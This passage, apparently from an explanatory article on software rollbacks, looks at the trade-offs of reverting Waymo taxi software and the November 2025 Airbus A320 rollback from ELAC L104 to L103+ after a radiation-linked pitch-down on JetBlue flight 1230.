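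A rollback also brings back the faults that the newer version fixed. Removing the labour patch would make the pull-over button work again, but the taxi would again fail to respond to a woman in labour. Support staff would have to watch for medical emergencies until the next version was ready. Returning Waymo's taxis to the software from before August 2025 should have removed the priority conflict described in the recall, but Atlanta's count of school bus violations goes back to May.

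### The Airbus A320's return to earlier software

In November 2025, airlines had to return thousands of Airbus aircraft to an earlier version of their flight-control software, and many did it over a single weekend. The reason was that JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, had pitched down on 30 October while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to a preliminary account republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA.

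The aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll, were running L104, a software version Airbus had developed to make the aircraft safer. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), L104 added a limit on how far the nose can rise when certain failures have put the flight controls into a backup mode, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. L104 also kept some other protections working after failures that would previously have disabled them.

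On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or back. The radiation was not new, but the vulnerability was a regression, which EASA, the European aviation regulator, described as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

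Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how he and his colleagues protected the Airbus A380's landing gear software against changed bits. They stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle damaged one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. He suspects that L104 added a function that lacked enough of this kind of protection and that the other computer channels did not check, but he calls this a guess.

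The official findings are also tentative. According to the preliminary account, Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor. BEA noted that the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor". Investigators have not published a final explanation of which data changed or why the aircraft's other safeguards did not prevent the pitch-down.

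If the explanation is right, ordinary regression tests could easily have missed the fault. The L104 software could have responded correctly to every simulated flight as long as its memory was undamaged. To find such a fault, engineers have to change bits deliberately while the software is running and check that the aircraft stays under control. A program with 1,000 critical values of 32 bits each has 32,000 bits to change, and the effect of each change may depend on when it happens. In this case, it would have been particularly important to test changes made as one computer takes over from another.

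A gradual release didn't reveal the fault quickly either. Airbus was already offering L104 to airlines in early 2024, more than a year and a half before the JetBlue flight, and airlines had installed it on a growing number of aircraft during that time. This was in effect a long staged release, though not one designed to look for this fault. The timeline conflicts with Daniels's surprise that the upset came so soon after the update.

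### What the rollback cost

Airbus told airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft. Airlines could upload the old software to some computers but had to replace others. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*, and Wizz Air finished the work on its whole fleet overnight. EASA made the instruction mandatory but allowed an affected aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

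There was no reason to stage this change. EASA warned that in the worst case the elevators could move enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. L103+ had already been in service for years, and Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes* reports that Airbus had determined that reverting to it eliminated the risk. If 1,000 aircraft make four flights a day for a year without this kind of upset, the 3/n bound is about two upsets per million flights, and no test programme for a new patch could have produced that much evidence over a weekend.

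The aircraft that returned to L103+ presumably lost the protections L104 had added. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) attributes about a third of fatal airline accidents from 2005 to 2025 to loss of control in flight, the danger L104 was meant to reduce. But the new pitch limit helps only when other systems have already failed and the pilot keeps pulling the nose up. The fault in L104 could affect an aircraft that was otherwise working normally, so going back was the better choice. In 2026 Airbus still listed the pitch limit as fitted to 20% of A320-family aircraft, but did not say whether that included those that had returned to L103+.

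Rolling back past L103+ would have restored an earlier fault on many of the aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) had made L103+ mandatory for the newer A320neo family because simulations had shown that the older software could make the flight path unstable after take-off if two or three airspeed sensors gave similar wrong readings. This had never happened in service, but EASA banned versions L98 to L103 from those aircraft once airlines had installed L103+.

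Before airlines installed L103+, pilots protected against the airspeed problem with an extra speed check during take-off. EASA told airlines to remove the temporary instructions for this check from the flight manual after installing L103+. An aircraft that went back to L103 would therefore have had the old fault again, but its flight manual would no longer have included the check.

The July 2026 directive also allows later ELAC versions other than L104 if Airbus has approved them for the aircraft. Airlines can therefore move to a newer version without first reinstalling the one that caused the problem.
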